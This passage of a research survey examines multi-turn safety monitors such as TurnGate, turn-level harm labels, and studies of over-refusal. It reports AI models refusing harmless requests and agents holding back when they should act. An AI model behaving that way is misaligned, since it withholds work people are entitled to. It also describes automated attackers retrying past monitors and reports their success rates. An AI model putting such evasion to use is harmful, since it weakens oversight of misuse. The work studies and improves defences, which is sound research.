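The decisive step is harder to find in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed logs with an average of 156 steps, in which the decisive step typically came 48 steps before the end. The paper's best method found it in 24.1% of cases, and Luo and colleagues' method found it in 21.8% to 23.6%. Allowing an error of up to five steps raised Luo and colleagues' results only to between 33% and 36%, so most of their method's misses were off by more than five steps.

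People also struggle with the task. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently labelled the same log, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and removed logs that remained ambiguous. The final labels should be better than one person's first attempt, but a model may still score low partly because some failures have more than one reasonable choice of step.

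Deliberately creating the failures avoids some of this ambiguity. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed logs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. The location of each error is therefore known, though injected errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *AgenTracer* instead labels steps by counterfactual replay, much as MTAG-Bench does for user turns.

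*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to learning from conversation-level flags. Its method, SOAP, learns from logs known only to have failed. A language model converts each step into a list of numbers, and SOAP finds the main patterns of variation among the steps. Most steps in a failed log are ordinary, so SOAP gives a high error score to any step that fits a chosen set of these patterns poorly.

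These scores run into the same problem as a signal that peaks late. After an agent clicks the wrong link, the error messages and failed retries that follow may look more abnormal than the click itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination". To correct it, SOAP uses the language model's attention to estimate how much each later step depends on each earlier one, and passes part of the later scores back:

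new score = own score + γ × weighted average score of the later steps that depend on it.

Suppose the wrong click scores 3, the last failed retry scores 5, and the later steps that depend on the click average 5. If γ is 0.6, the click's new score is 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6. The last retry has no later steps, so its score stays at 5, and SOAP now attributes the failure to the click.

On the shorter Who&When logs, this correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, compared with 39.7% for the best competing method using the same language model. On the longer logs, where one would expect more contamination, it raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 34.5%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose settings such as γ and the set of patterns using a fifth of the logs, for which they had the decisive steps. A developer with only failed logs would have to choose these settings without knowing the decisive steps.

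## TurnGate: training on the first turn that enables harm

Finding the decisive step in a failed log helps someone who investigates afterwards, but a live monitor has to decide when to step in before anyone knows how the conversation will end. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor can't learn this from conversation-level labels, and that one trained on them may block people who are still asking harmless questions. They therefore built a dataset that marks the turn at which a monitor should act, and used it to train a monitor called TurnGate.

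### The turn that completes the harm

TurnGate reads each of the assistant's answers before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. Blocking an answer ends the conversation. Shen and colleagues count a user's message and the answer to it as one turn, so the eight-message hospital conversation has four turns.

For a harmful goal g, they define the closure turn as

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1,

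where xₜ contains the conversation so far, the latest message and the answer awaiting delivery. Suff is 1 if this material would be enough for a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise. If no turn meets the condition, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block. This is the enabling sense of "offending turn". In the hospital conversation, closure comes at the second turn, when the assistant has written the payroll email.

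The closure turn depends on the answer as well as the question. If the assistant had answered the email request with general advice on running a training exercise, the user would still have had no email to send, and the monitor should have let the reply through. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish that reply from one that contains the email. Labels made by replacing and replaying user turns, as in MTAG-Bench, can't single out an answer either.

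The definition also depends on things no monitor can see, such as the user's goal. A real security trainer who receives the same email has a harmless goal, so t* is infinite even though the text is identical. TurnGate doesn't receive g, so it must treat both users alike at that turn. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn can also vary with what the attacker already knows.

### The cost of early, late and false blocks

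Shen and colleagues treat monitoring as a stopping problem with five possible outcomes. The objective is the average value over all conversations.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Harmful conversation blocked at closure | + u(hit) |
| Harmless conversation never blocked | + u(harmless) |
| Harmless conversation blocked | − c(false) |
| Harmful conversation not blocked by closure | − c(miss) |
| Harmful conversation blocked before closure | − c(early) × (1 − φ) |

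φ measures how close an early block came to closure. In the strict version it is always 0. In the linear version it is the turn of the block divided by the closure turn, and in the squared version it is that fraction squared.

Suppose a user gathers pieces of a harmful plan over three turns, would get the last piece in turn 4, and asks a follow-up in turn 5. The table sets every constant in the objective to 1 and uses the linear φ. The other columns show the credit a monitor would earn in testing.

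| Blocked at | Objective | Strict credit | Linear credit | Squared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Turn 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The block at turn 5 counts as a miss because the user already has the answer from turn 4. Under strict credit, stopping this attacker two turns early scores no higher than letting them finish.

The penalty for blocking an attacker too early protects harmless users who might send the same first messages. But the objective also includes harmless conversations, where blocking already incurs the penalty c(false). If the training data contain enough harmless conversations that open the way the attacks do, the early-block penalty would count the same error twice. It is most useful when the data lack such conversations.

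### Sixteen thousand dialogues

The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset consists of automated conversations with GPT-5.2 about chemistry and cybersecurity. Each starts from a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection that matches harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. Shen and colleagues generated 20 dialogues from each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless seeds, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The harmless ones are hard negatives, meaning they are easy to mistake for harmful ones. In one, the user asks academic questions about the sociology of drug trafficking, and three other monitors each block it at a different turn.

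All dialogues from one seed go into the same set, either training, validation or test. The test set has about 60 harmful and 60 harmless seeds. Its roughly 2,400 dialogues give less certainty than 2,400 independent ones would, because the 20 dialogues about each request tend to succeed or fail together.

TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. At every turn it reads the conversation so far and outputs one token, 0 to block or 1 to pass. The first stage of training labels closure turns "block" and all other turns "pass". If dialogues average four turns, only one example in eight is labeled "block", so a model that always passes is right on most of them. To counter this, Shen and colleagues weight each example by the size of its reward in the table below. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the same rewards.

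| Turn | Reward for passing | Reward for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Before closure | + u(harmless) | − c(early) × (1 − φ) |
| At closure | − c(miss) | + u(hit) |
| Any turn of a harmless dialogue | + u(harmless) | − c(false) |

These rewards add up over a conversation, which can change how the outcomes rank. With every constant at 1 and no discount for later rewards, a block at turn 4 in the earlier example earns 3 + 1 = 4. A block at turn 2 earns only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while missing the harm earns 3 − 1 = 2, so a miss ranks above an early block, the reverse of their order in the objective. To restore that order here, a developer would have to set the penalty for a miss above 2.5, and higher still for longer conversations. TurnGate's settings probably did favour blocking, since reinforcement learning halved its misses.

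### What the turn labels improved

The table gives results on the test set, as percentages in every column except the last. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless dialogues that the monitor leaves alone and its average linear credit on harmful ones. The two GPT-5.2 monitors received instructions but no training for the task.

| Monitor | Harmless blocked | Harm missed | Blocked early | Blocked at closure | F1 |
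|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, reads answers | 17.4 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-4B, conversation labels | 39.1 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-4B, turn labels | 7.0 | 73.8 | 9.8 | 16.3 | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-4B, weighted turn labels | 16.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 0.610 |
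| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 0.699 |

TurnGate has the highest F1 and the most blocks at exactly the right turn. It still blocks one harmless dialogue in six, and about half of its blocks in harmful dialogues come early.

The fourth row is the same model trained without closure turns, so it tests the claim about conversation-level labels. This version beat the one with plain turn labels on missed harm, exact timing and F1, whichever form of credit one uses. These figures don't support Shen and colleagues' statement that it "underperforms turn-level methods across the board". Turn labels gave better overall results only once the training weighted them.

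Comparing only the harmful dialogues that each version blocked gives better evidence for the claim. The version trained on conversation labels blocked 31% of these at the closure turn, compared with 62% for plain turn labels, 55% for weighted turn labels and 50% for TurnGate. It also blocked more than twice as many harmless dialogues as TurnGate. Turn labels therefore seem to teach timing. Reinforcement learning mainly made the monitor more likely to block. Misses fell by 20 percentage points, while early blocks rose by 13 and blocks at the closure turn rose by 7.

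The comparison still doesn't show that a monitor can't learn when to act from conversation-level labels. A fairer test would tune the conversation-label version to block 16.6% of harmless dialogues, as TurnGate does, and then compare the misses. A developer could do this by raising the probability required before it blocks. Shen and colleagues also didn't try a pooling rule that would let the conversation label correct the scores of individual turns.

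In another respect, the dataset may make conversation-level labels look more useful than they would be on real moderation logs. Every harmful dialogue in it stops at closure, so the full transcript labelled "harmful" is exactly the prefix that a monitor should block. Real logs often continue long after the harm, so a model trained on them would get less information about when to block.

It is also unclear how much TurnGate gains from reading the answers. GPT-5.2 did much better when it was given only the user's messages than when it was given the answers too. But the prompts also differed, with one about the purpose of the messages taken together and the other about whether the latest exchange produced harmful content. Training TurnGate with the answers hidden would separate the effect of the answers from that of the prompt, but Shen and colleagues report no such version.

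### Attackers who try again

In a live test, an automated attacker could respond to blocks and start again from an earlier point. Against TurnGate, it achieved 26% of the harmful goals with one round of attempts and nearly 68% with five. With five rounds against Intention Analysis, which asks a language model to work out the user's purpose, it achieved about 77%. A persistent attacker can therefore still get past a monitor that usually blocks in time, particularly if a block ends only one conversation and doesn't affect the next.

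TurnGate also helped in settings that differed from its training. It lowered the attacker's success rate in 10 of 12 categories of harm from other test collections, by as much as 45% for illegal goods, according to the project page, *TurnGate* (2026). It gave some protection to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its training conversations came from GPT-5.2. It also gave some protection against a different automated attacker, but the gains were smaller. The live tests measure only successful attacks, so they don't show how many harmless users TurnGate would have blocked in these settings.

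TurnGate missed more harmful dialogues when tested on a subject it wasn't trained on. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. On chemistry dialogues, training on cybersecurity instead of chemistry raised the miss rate from 11.8% to 41.2% and the false-block rate from 2.6% to 26.1%.

The two monitors trained and tested on a single subject blocked 2.6% and 7.1% of harmless dialogues, while the monitor trained on both subjects blocked 16.6%. Mixing the subjects may have made the task harder. But all the experiments used the same random seed, so some of the difference could be variation between training runs.

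None of these figures measures the false-block rate on ordinary traffic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading generated conversations can be. Its detector separated human-written attacks from generated harmless chats with an AUC of 0.98, but the AUC was 0.76 with real harmless chats. A threshold chosen on the generated chats flagged over 90% of the real harmless ones. TurnGate might do better, because its harmless dialogues are designed to resemble attacks and most real chats don't resemble them. But real chats also tend to be less orderly and may combine several subjects.

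### How far to trust the closure labels

A language model that knows the harmful goal decides when a dialogue has reached closure by grading the assistant's help from refusal to full success. Shen and colleagues then had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that the material was sufficient at the marked turn and insufficient one turn earlier. They resolved the inconsistencies but don't say how many there were, and they report no comparison with human experts. Both models could tend to accept an answer that sounds complete but wouldn't work, which would put the label too early.

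Harmless dialogues, by contrast, get an infinite closure turn because their seed was harmless, whatever the assistant went on to reveal. If a harmless question about a dangerous chemical led to an answer detailed enough to misuse, training would still penalize TurnGate for blocking the answer. This labeling suits a policy that judges users by their purpose, but a monitor that can't observe the purpose receives contradictory examples.

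Ending every harmful dialogue at closure has two further effects. Late blocks can't occur in the offline test, so a miss means the monitor never blocked. TurnGate also had no training on turns after closure. In live use the conversation would continue, and a monitor that passed the crucial answer might still block the next one and limit the damage.

The other effect is that a dialogue's length might predict whether it is harmful. TurnGate receives one turn at a time, so its input doesn't show whether a turn is the last, but it does show how many turns there have been. If most harmless dialogues ended after two turns and most harmful ones reached closure at the third, a rule that blocked the third turn of every dialogue would do well regardless of content. Harmless dialogues could plausibly be shorter, because they end once the assistant has fully answered the question, and a cooperative assistant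 may do that quickly.

Shen and colleagues report neither the distribution of dialogue lengths nor the score of a rule that uses only the turn number. Judging by their averages, TurnGate's early blocks came about two turns before closure and a little under halfway to it, so closure in those dialogues came at around the fourth turn. With so few turns to choose from, even a crude guess based on turn number would often be right.

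Conversation length has revealed the label in other datasets. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found that in CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 conversations, every example of gradually building risk has three user turns and every contrasting example has one, so counting turns separates the two groups perfectly. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used classifiers to distinguish successful automated attacks from failed ones. The successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while the failed ones ran to the limit of eight. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.991, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when the conversations were cut to the same length.

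TurnGate can't be relying on turn numbers alone, because it would then have transferred between chemistry and cybersecurity with little loss, assuming dialogues in the two subjects have similar lengths. But turn numbers could still account for part of its success within a subject.

This would be easy to check. Mishra and colleagues paired each risky conversation with a harmless one on the same topic, both with eight user turns. It would take less work to test only on conversation lengths that occur in both groups. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) did this and reports that its detector still caught 98.3% of scams, with false alarms in 2.7% of harmless conversations.

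### The case for stopping sooner

Conversation-level detection doesn't require deciding exactly which turn gives enough help to enable harm, and its labels are far easier to collect. Hu and colleagues trained their strong jailbreak detector on such labels alone, and they describe how it could score each new prefix of a conversation and raise an alert once the score passes a threshold. Some developers also prefer to intervene early. *HRGuard* (2026), a system that limits AI help with manipulating people in relationships, intervenes mostly at the second turn, which its developers argue is better than responding after a plan is complete. With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, it cut harmful compliance from 34.8% to 1.3%, but made the AI slightly less helpful to users who were victims of manipulation.

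*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) makes a similar argument about picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges over several requests. It recommends judging all the requests together before the system draws the next image, and ending the session if they reveal a hateful purpose. The earlier panels already exist by the time the last one completes the message. Sheta and colleagues would also act before the assistant writes an answer, since software may log or copy harmful text even if the user never sees it. The danger is greater with AI agents, whose answers can trigger actions that nobody can undo. TurnGate waits for a complete answer, which would be too late in that case unless the system also held back the actions.

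Waiting for closure is also risky because the monitor may fail to recognize it. Suppose a platform considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false block, and at turn 2 it estimates a probability p that the user is an attacker. If it waits, TurnGate will miss 17.7% of attackers and block 16.6% of harmless users anyway. Blocking now avoids an expected loss of 100 × 0.177 × p from misses but adds 0.834 × (1 − p) from extra false blocks. The two are equal at p = 0.045, so the platform should block once the chance of an attack exceeds about 4.5%, which could happen well before closure. The same reasoning can justify an early alarm in a grooming chat, but it gets weaker as the monitor gets better at recognizing closure.

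*THRD* (2026), a defence that judges the whole history, instead accepts a delay. It evaluates each answer after the user has received it and uses the result to raise the risk score at the next turn, on the grounds that one partly helpful answer rarely completes the harm. This works early in an attack, but at the closure turn the score rises only after the user has what they need.

Early stopping can also make a service unusable for many people if it relies on a poor detector. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested detectors for single prompts on 2,400 conversations, some of them from the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset. Its own system flagged 50.8% of harmless conversations when it read each one whole, and 59.7% when it scored turns separately and flagged a conversation for any suspicious turn. Stopping at the first such turn would have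 cut off most of the harmless conversations.

A compromise is to use turn labels only for setting the threshold. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses scores from existing classifiers and a small set of attacks, each labelled with the first turn that a monitor must not let through. It chooses the least strict threshold that stops enough of these attacks by the labelled turn. To guarantee stopping 90% of future attacks, the threshold must stop 55 out of 60 labelled ones, or all 15 if there are only 15. With 15 attacks, a 95% guarantee requires blocking everything.

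The guarantee covers late blocks but not early or false ones. When Zhang and colleagues limited false refusals to 5%, the share of attacks that got through ranged from 3.4% to 47.2% across six datasets, and it was highest for attacks written by people against an assistant set up to comply easily. The guarantee also assumes future attacks resemble the labelled ones. It held in most but not all of their tests with unfamiliar attack strategies.

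## Refusals: what models learn when harmless text is blamed

When a monitor blocks a harmless message, one user doesn't get an answer. If a wrong training label caused the mistake, the monitor will block similar messages from everyone, and a chatbot trained on the same label may learn to refuse them even without the monitor.

### How an innocent question gets blocked

Suppose a developer has 100 flagged and 100 safe conversations. A harmless question about why some acids give off fumes appears in 60 of the flagged conversations and 10 of the safe ones. Label copying gives each turn its conversation's label, so the question is marked unsafe 60 times and safe 10 times. A monitor that fits these labels scores the question 60/70, or about 0.86, and blocks everyone who asks it if the threshold is 0.8.

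Almost all of the users the monitor blocked would be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 on the platform is harmful, and the question is as common in harmful and safe conversations as it was in the training data. Out of a million conversations, 600 harmful ones and 99,900 safe ones would contain the question, so the monitor would block more than 160 harmless users for every attacker.

Adding 50 hard negatives, which are safe conversations that contain the question, lowers the score to 60/120, or 0.5. Even six would bring it below the threshold. Adding 10,000 safe conversations about cooking would change nothing, because none of them contains the question. With correct turn-level labels, all 70 copies of the question would count as safe, so the developer wouldn't need extra examples.

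The wrong labels, the missing examples and the threshold all contribute to this block. To find out which matters in a real system, researchers have to change each one while keeping the others fixed.

### Labelling harm word by word

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, changed the labels by marking every token of a model's answer as harmful or harmless. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompts with answers from language models. Some answers came from an existing labelled collection, and the team generated others with a model that lacks safety training. Three moderation services voted on whether each generated answer was harmful.

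A language model then split the answers into sentences and labelled each one. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if at least one of its sentences was labelled harmful, and a harmless answer only if none were. Finally, in each harmful sentence, they labelled the content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. In "confirm your bank details on this page", the words "confirm", "bank", "details" and "page" would count as harmful.

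The labels therefore identify harmful sentences better than harmful words. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful. If these labels are right, giving every sentence and word the answer's label would mislabel 54% of the sentences and 67% of the words.

Li and colleagues inspected labels by hand but report no rate of agreement with human annotators, so it is hard to know how often the labels are right. They also instructed the labelling model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", and a sentence about suicide prevention can be sensitive without being harmful.

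The filter may also have made the data easier. Between collection and the final dataset, the number of harmful answers fell by 9% and the number of harmless ones by 45%. If the filter caused the whole drop, the labelling model marked a sentence as harmful in almost half of the answers labelled harmless overall. Some of these answers may have been harmful, but the rest were hard negatives, which are needed to train a monitor and would have made the test harder.

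### Copied labels against finer ones

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on FineHarm. It scores each token as the chatbot writes it and stops the answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens, usually four. They trained four versions, each on a different kind of token label. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Tokens labelled harmful | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Macro-F1 |
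|---|---|---|---|
| Every token in a harmful answer (label copying) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 95.4 |
| Tokens whose likelihood differs sharply between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one | 17.4 | 0.8 | 89.9 |
| Words that GPT-4o-mini deleted to make the answer harmless | 5.6 | 9.0 | 92.8 |
| Content words in harmful sentences | 2.1 | 2.0 | 97.9 |

The first and last rows are good evidence that label placement matters, because copying the label nearly tripled the false alarms. The grooming experiment showed a much larger difference between copied labels and turn labels. One likely reason is that risky turns are sparse in grooming chats, whereas harmful words are common in FineHarm's harmful answers.

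Finer labels aren't always better. The two methods in the middle rows label individual tokens, but both had a lower macro-F1 than copying did. The test scores whole answers, so it can't show which method found the harmful words.

### Training on tokens and answers together

The monitor learns from both levels of label at once. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer from its last token, and the developers remove this scorer before use. The total loss is

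L = α × L(tokens) + (1 − α) × L(answer) + β × L(consistency).

The consistency term links the two scorers. If c is the harm score for the whole answer and m is the highest token score, it is

L(consistency) = −log(1 − c + c × m).

The term penalizes the monitor for scoring an answer as harmful without scoring any of its tokens as harmful. With c at 0.9 and m at 0.2, the loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.27. Raising m to 0.95 cuts it to about 0.05. The term barely penalizes the monitor for scoring a token as harmful in an answer it scores as harmless. With c at 0.1 and m at 0.9, the loss is only 0.01.

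In the test without token labels (α = 0), Li and colleagues report frequent false alarms, which they attribute to relying only on answer-level information. But the consistency term is then the only loss on the token scores, and its slope with respect to the highest token score, m, is −c/(1 − c + cm), which is never positive. Training can therefore push m up but never directly down, so we would expect false alarms. The version with copied labels is a fairer test of what a model can learn from answer-level labels.

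Token labels alone weren't enough either. Without the answer-level scorer, the largest monitor missed 18.6% of harmful answers, compared with 2.8% for the full version, though it flagged fewer harmless ones (1.2% compared with 2.3%).

### What the early stops show

The three sizes of monitor reached macro-F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9 after reading 18% of a harmful answer on average. They stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the text. An ordinary classifier of the largest size flagged 37% of harmless answers when run after every token. It had been trained only on complete answers, and a long answer gives it many chances to make a mistake.

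The monitor also reads the user's prompt, so it may have stopped harmful answers without detecting the harm in them. In FineHarm, 99% of harmful answers respond to harmful prompts, compared with 37% of harmless answers. Many of the harmless answers to harmful prompts are presumably refusals, which are easy to recognize from their opening words. A monitor could do well just by checking whether the prompt is harmful and whether the answer starts with a refusal. Hiding the prompt from the monitor would test this, as would counting how many stops came after the first harmful sentence.

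The monitor did worse on other data. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts for testing hate-speech detectors, the largest version flagged a quarter of the harmless texts. On ToxicChat, a set of messages between people and chatbots, it missed 57% of the harmful ones. *NExT-Guard*, a 2026 conference paper, criticizes token-level training as expensive and prone to overfitting. The paper's method instead reads token-level signs of risk from the internal representations of a safeguard trained on complete texts.

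### Blaming part of an answer

Developers can also use a monitor's token scores to train the chatbot itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of answers in which one is preferred and the other rejected. It gives each answer y the value

φ(y) = γ × [log π(y) − log π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability from the original model, and γ is a constant. Training raises φ for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each token in the rejected answer gets the same blame, including a polite opening. This is label copying in another form.

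Li and colleagues weighted each token's term in the rejected answer's sum by their monitor's harm score for that token. Suppose a rejected answer has 30 harmful tokens that score 0.9 and 70 harmless ones that score 0.05. Under ordinary DPO, the harmless tokens have 70% of the total weight. With the scores, they have 3.5 (70 × 0.05) out of 30.5, or about 11%.

The researchers applied both methods to an uncensored Llama 3.1 model, and GPT-4.1 rated the results for safety from 1 to 10. Across the eight published categories of harm, the average score was 3.3 before training, 3.5 after DPO and 4.2 after the token-level version. Most of the token-level version's lead over DPO came from one category, emotional harm, where it scored 7.2 and DPO scored 2.6. Without that category, DPO averages 3.6 and the token-level version 3.8. On physical harm, the token-level version scored 3.9, no better than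 the untrained model, while DPO scored 5.7. Each category's average seems to come from only about ten prompts, so differences of this size could be chance.

Helpfulness fell from 6.9 to 5.6 with DPO and to 5.4 with the token-level version. The token-level version would probably have scored higher if blaming fewer harmless tokens protected useful behaviour. However, the two methods also used different values of γ, and Li and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so their experiment doesn't show whether blaming tokens more accurately reduces those refusals.

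### Refusing the harmless part of a request

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how refusals spread. Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals, so the refusal applies to the whole request even if only a few words make it harmful. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from such requests and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally.

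An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 4% of these harmless versions before safety training and 71% after it, even though harmless requests made up four fifths of the training weight. Refusals fell as the harmless versions were reworded to be less like the originals, down to 45% for the loosest paraphrases. This suggests that the model had learned to refuse the harmless wording as well as the harm.

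Xue and colleagues then changed the harmless examples in training. One version used about 22,000 general requests, and another used 248 examples generated from the harmless parts of the harmful requests.

| Llama 3 model | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
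| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

As in the chemistry example, a few relevant examples helped far more than many irrelevant ones. But the model with general examples refused almost every maths problem, and resemblance to harmful requests can't explain that. It may have learned to recognize the style of those examples and refuse anything else. With the matched examples, however, the model answered more of the harmful requests and still refused most of the hard harmless prompts.

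### Refusals triggered by wording

The best-known tests of this problem are XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues). Both use prompts that are harmless in context but contain language that looks risky (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026). *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest with questions such as how to "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights". Of the paper's 340 safe prompts, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 4% and Llama 3.3 refused 5%, but Qwen2-VL, a smaller model, refused 40% of the questions like the one about the lights.

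Automatic rephrasing that avoided the trigger words raised a Llama 3.1 model's compliance with safe prompts from 91.6% to 98.7%, while its compliance with unsafe prompts rose only from 68.5% to 70.0%. Reducing a model's attention to the trigger words was riskier. In an older Llama 2 model, it raised compliance with safe prompts from 86.8% to 96.4%, but also raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 28.5% to 44.0%.

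Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six recent models on prompts from ten public collections and describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated. Models still refuse many harmless requests on harder tests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Qwen 3.5 models complied with only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline prompts. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action or hold back, models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

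### Does an earlier turn cause a later refusal?

A sensitive message early in a conversation might make a model refuse a harmless one later. Yuan and colleagues' multi-turn test seems at first to show this. It has 30 scenarios, such as a fictional world of magic or a translation exercise, each with 20 prompts that are safe in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% over the last 15.

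However, the models saw the scenario description only with the first prompt. After that, they saw the new prompt and up to four of their own recent answers. Many of the prompts would be unsafe outside the scenario, so a model that refused one at turn 15 may have lost the information that made the prompt harmless. When Yuan and colleagues removed the earlier answers as well, compliance generally fell further, so those answers seem to have increased compliance on balance.

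Jordan's experiments are better controlled because they compare the same final request after different openings. They show that earlier turns can change whether a current model refuses, and that the effect of an earlier refusal differs between model families. Even answering a harmless factual question made all nine models less likely to comply with the next request, which asked for a critical opinion about real institutions. A later refusal therefore doesn't by itself show that the model was reacting to something sensitive.

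Researchers could isolate that cause by putting the same harmless request after a sensitive turn and after a neutral one of equal length. They could also measure how long the effect lasts. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests a related question, whether a model becomes helpful again once the user has explained a harmless purpose.

### Other causes of over-refusal

Better-placed labels wouldn't prevent every false refusal. TurnGate learned from labels on single turns and still blocked about one harmless dialogue in six. The form of the training answers also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety-training answers into a statement of refusal and an explanation, and finds that the statement contributes substantially to false refusals. Formulaic openings can have a similar effect even if they don't explicitly refuse.

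Training a model to refuse one prompt can also make it more likely to refuse others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a model during safety training and found that its probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. Toxic prompts resemble one another, so learning to refuse one helps the model refuse the others, but some of this effect carries over to harmless prompts.

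A more cautious threshold would make a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. *SSP-Bench* found this pattern, with a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation across 72 models between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones. So caution can't fully explain the differences between models.

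Youden's J helps distinguish a cautious model from one that is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones has a J of 0.05, and changing its threshold may not help much. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J near zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. A low J suggests that a model reacts to the wrong features, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to do so from misplaced labels.

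### When a monitor labels its own training data

A platform can make an early mistake worse by using its monitor's flags as labels for the next round of training. In the chemistry example, the monitor flags all 70 conversations that contain the question, including the 10 safe ones. If a new monitor is trained on these flags, the question's score rises from 0.86 to 1. New hard negatives can't correct the score, because the old monitor flags them too.

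The mistake can also spread to other messages. Suppose the remark "I'm studying for an exam" appears in 4 flagged conversations and 10 safe ones, and 8 of those 10 also contain the chemistry question. At first, the remark scores 4/14, or 0.29. Once the monitor has flagged those 8 conversations, the remark appears in 12 flagged conversations and 2 safe ones, and its score rises to 12/14, or 0.86. The new monitor therefore blocks students who make the remark but never ask the question.

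Blocking also leaves no evidence of the mistake, because the conversation ends at the question, before the user shows what they wanted. A platform could collect some of this evidence by letting a small random sample of low-risk flagged conversations continue and having people label them.

Li and colleagues tested one pass through such a loop. Existing moderation services voted on the labels for the newly generated answers in FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor learned from the resulting data, and its scores then helped train the Llama model. Each step could introduce errors. The researchers hope that monitors and chatbots will improve each other in a cycle, but they didn't train a new monitor on the safer model's answers, so their results don't show whether errors grow over several rounds.

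### Masking and down-weighting doubtful labels

Developers can limit the damage by masking doubtful turns, or leaving them out of the loss. If the developer masks the chemistry question in the 60 flagged conversations, only the 10 safe copies remain and the question's score falls to 0. But masking a harmful turn also removes the evidence against it. FineHarm's filter, which drops whole answers with conflicting labels, has a similar drawback. Subramanian and colleagues label text positive only if it passes their replacement test, yet their model still flagged harmless turns in many hard negatives.

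Down-weighting keeps the doubtful labels but reduces their influence. Giving every label copied from a flagged conversation half its normal weight lowers the question's score to 30/40, or 0.75, which is under the threshold. But this has the same effect as raising the threshold, because it halves the ratio of unsafe to safe labels for every kind of message. A threshold of 0.8 now does what a threshold of 0.89 did before. Down-weighting can separate the question from an offending turn only if their labels get different weights.

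Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, choose different weights by looking for training examples that the model fits unusually badly. They group dialogues by the number of turns and track the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss in each group. Any example whose loss l exceeds τ = μ + σ gets the weight

w = exp(−(l − τ)/τ),

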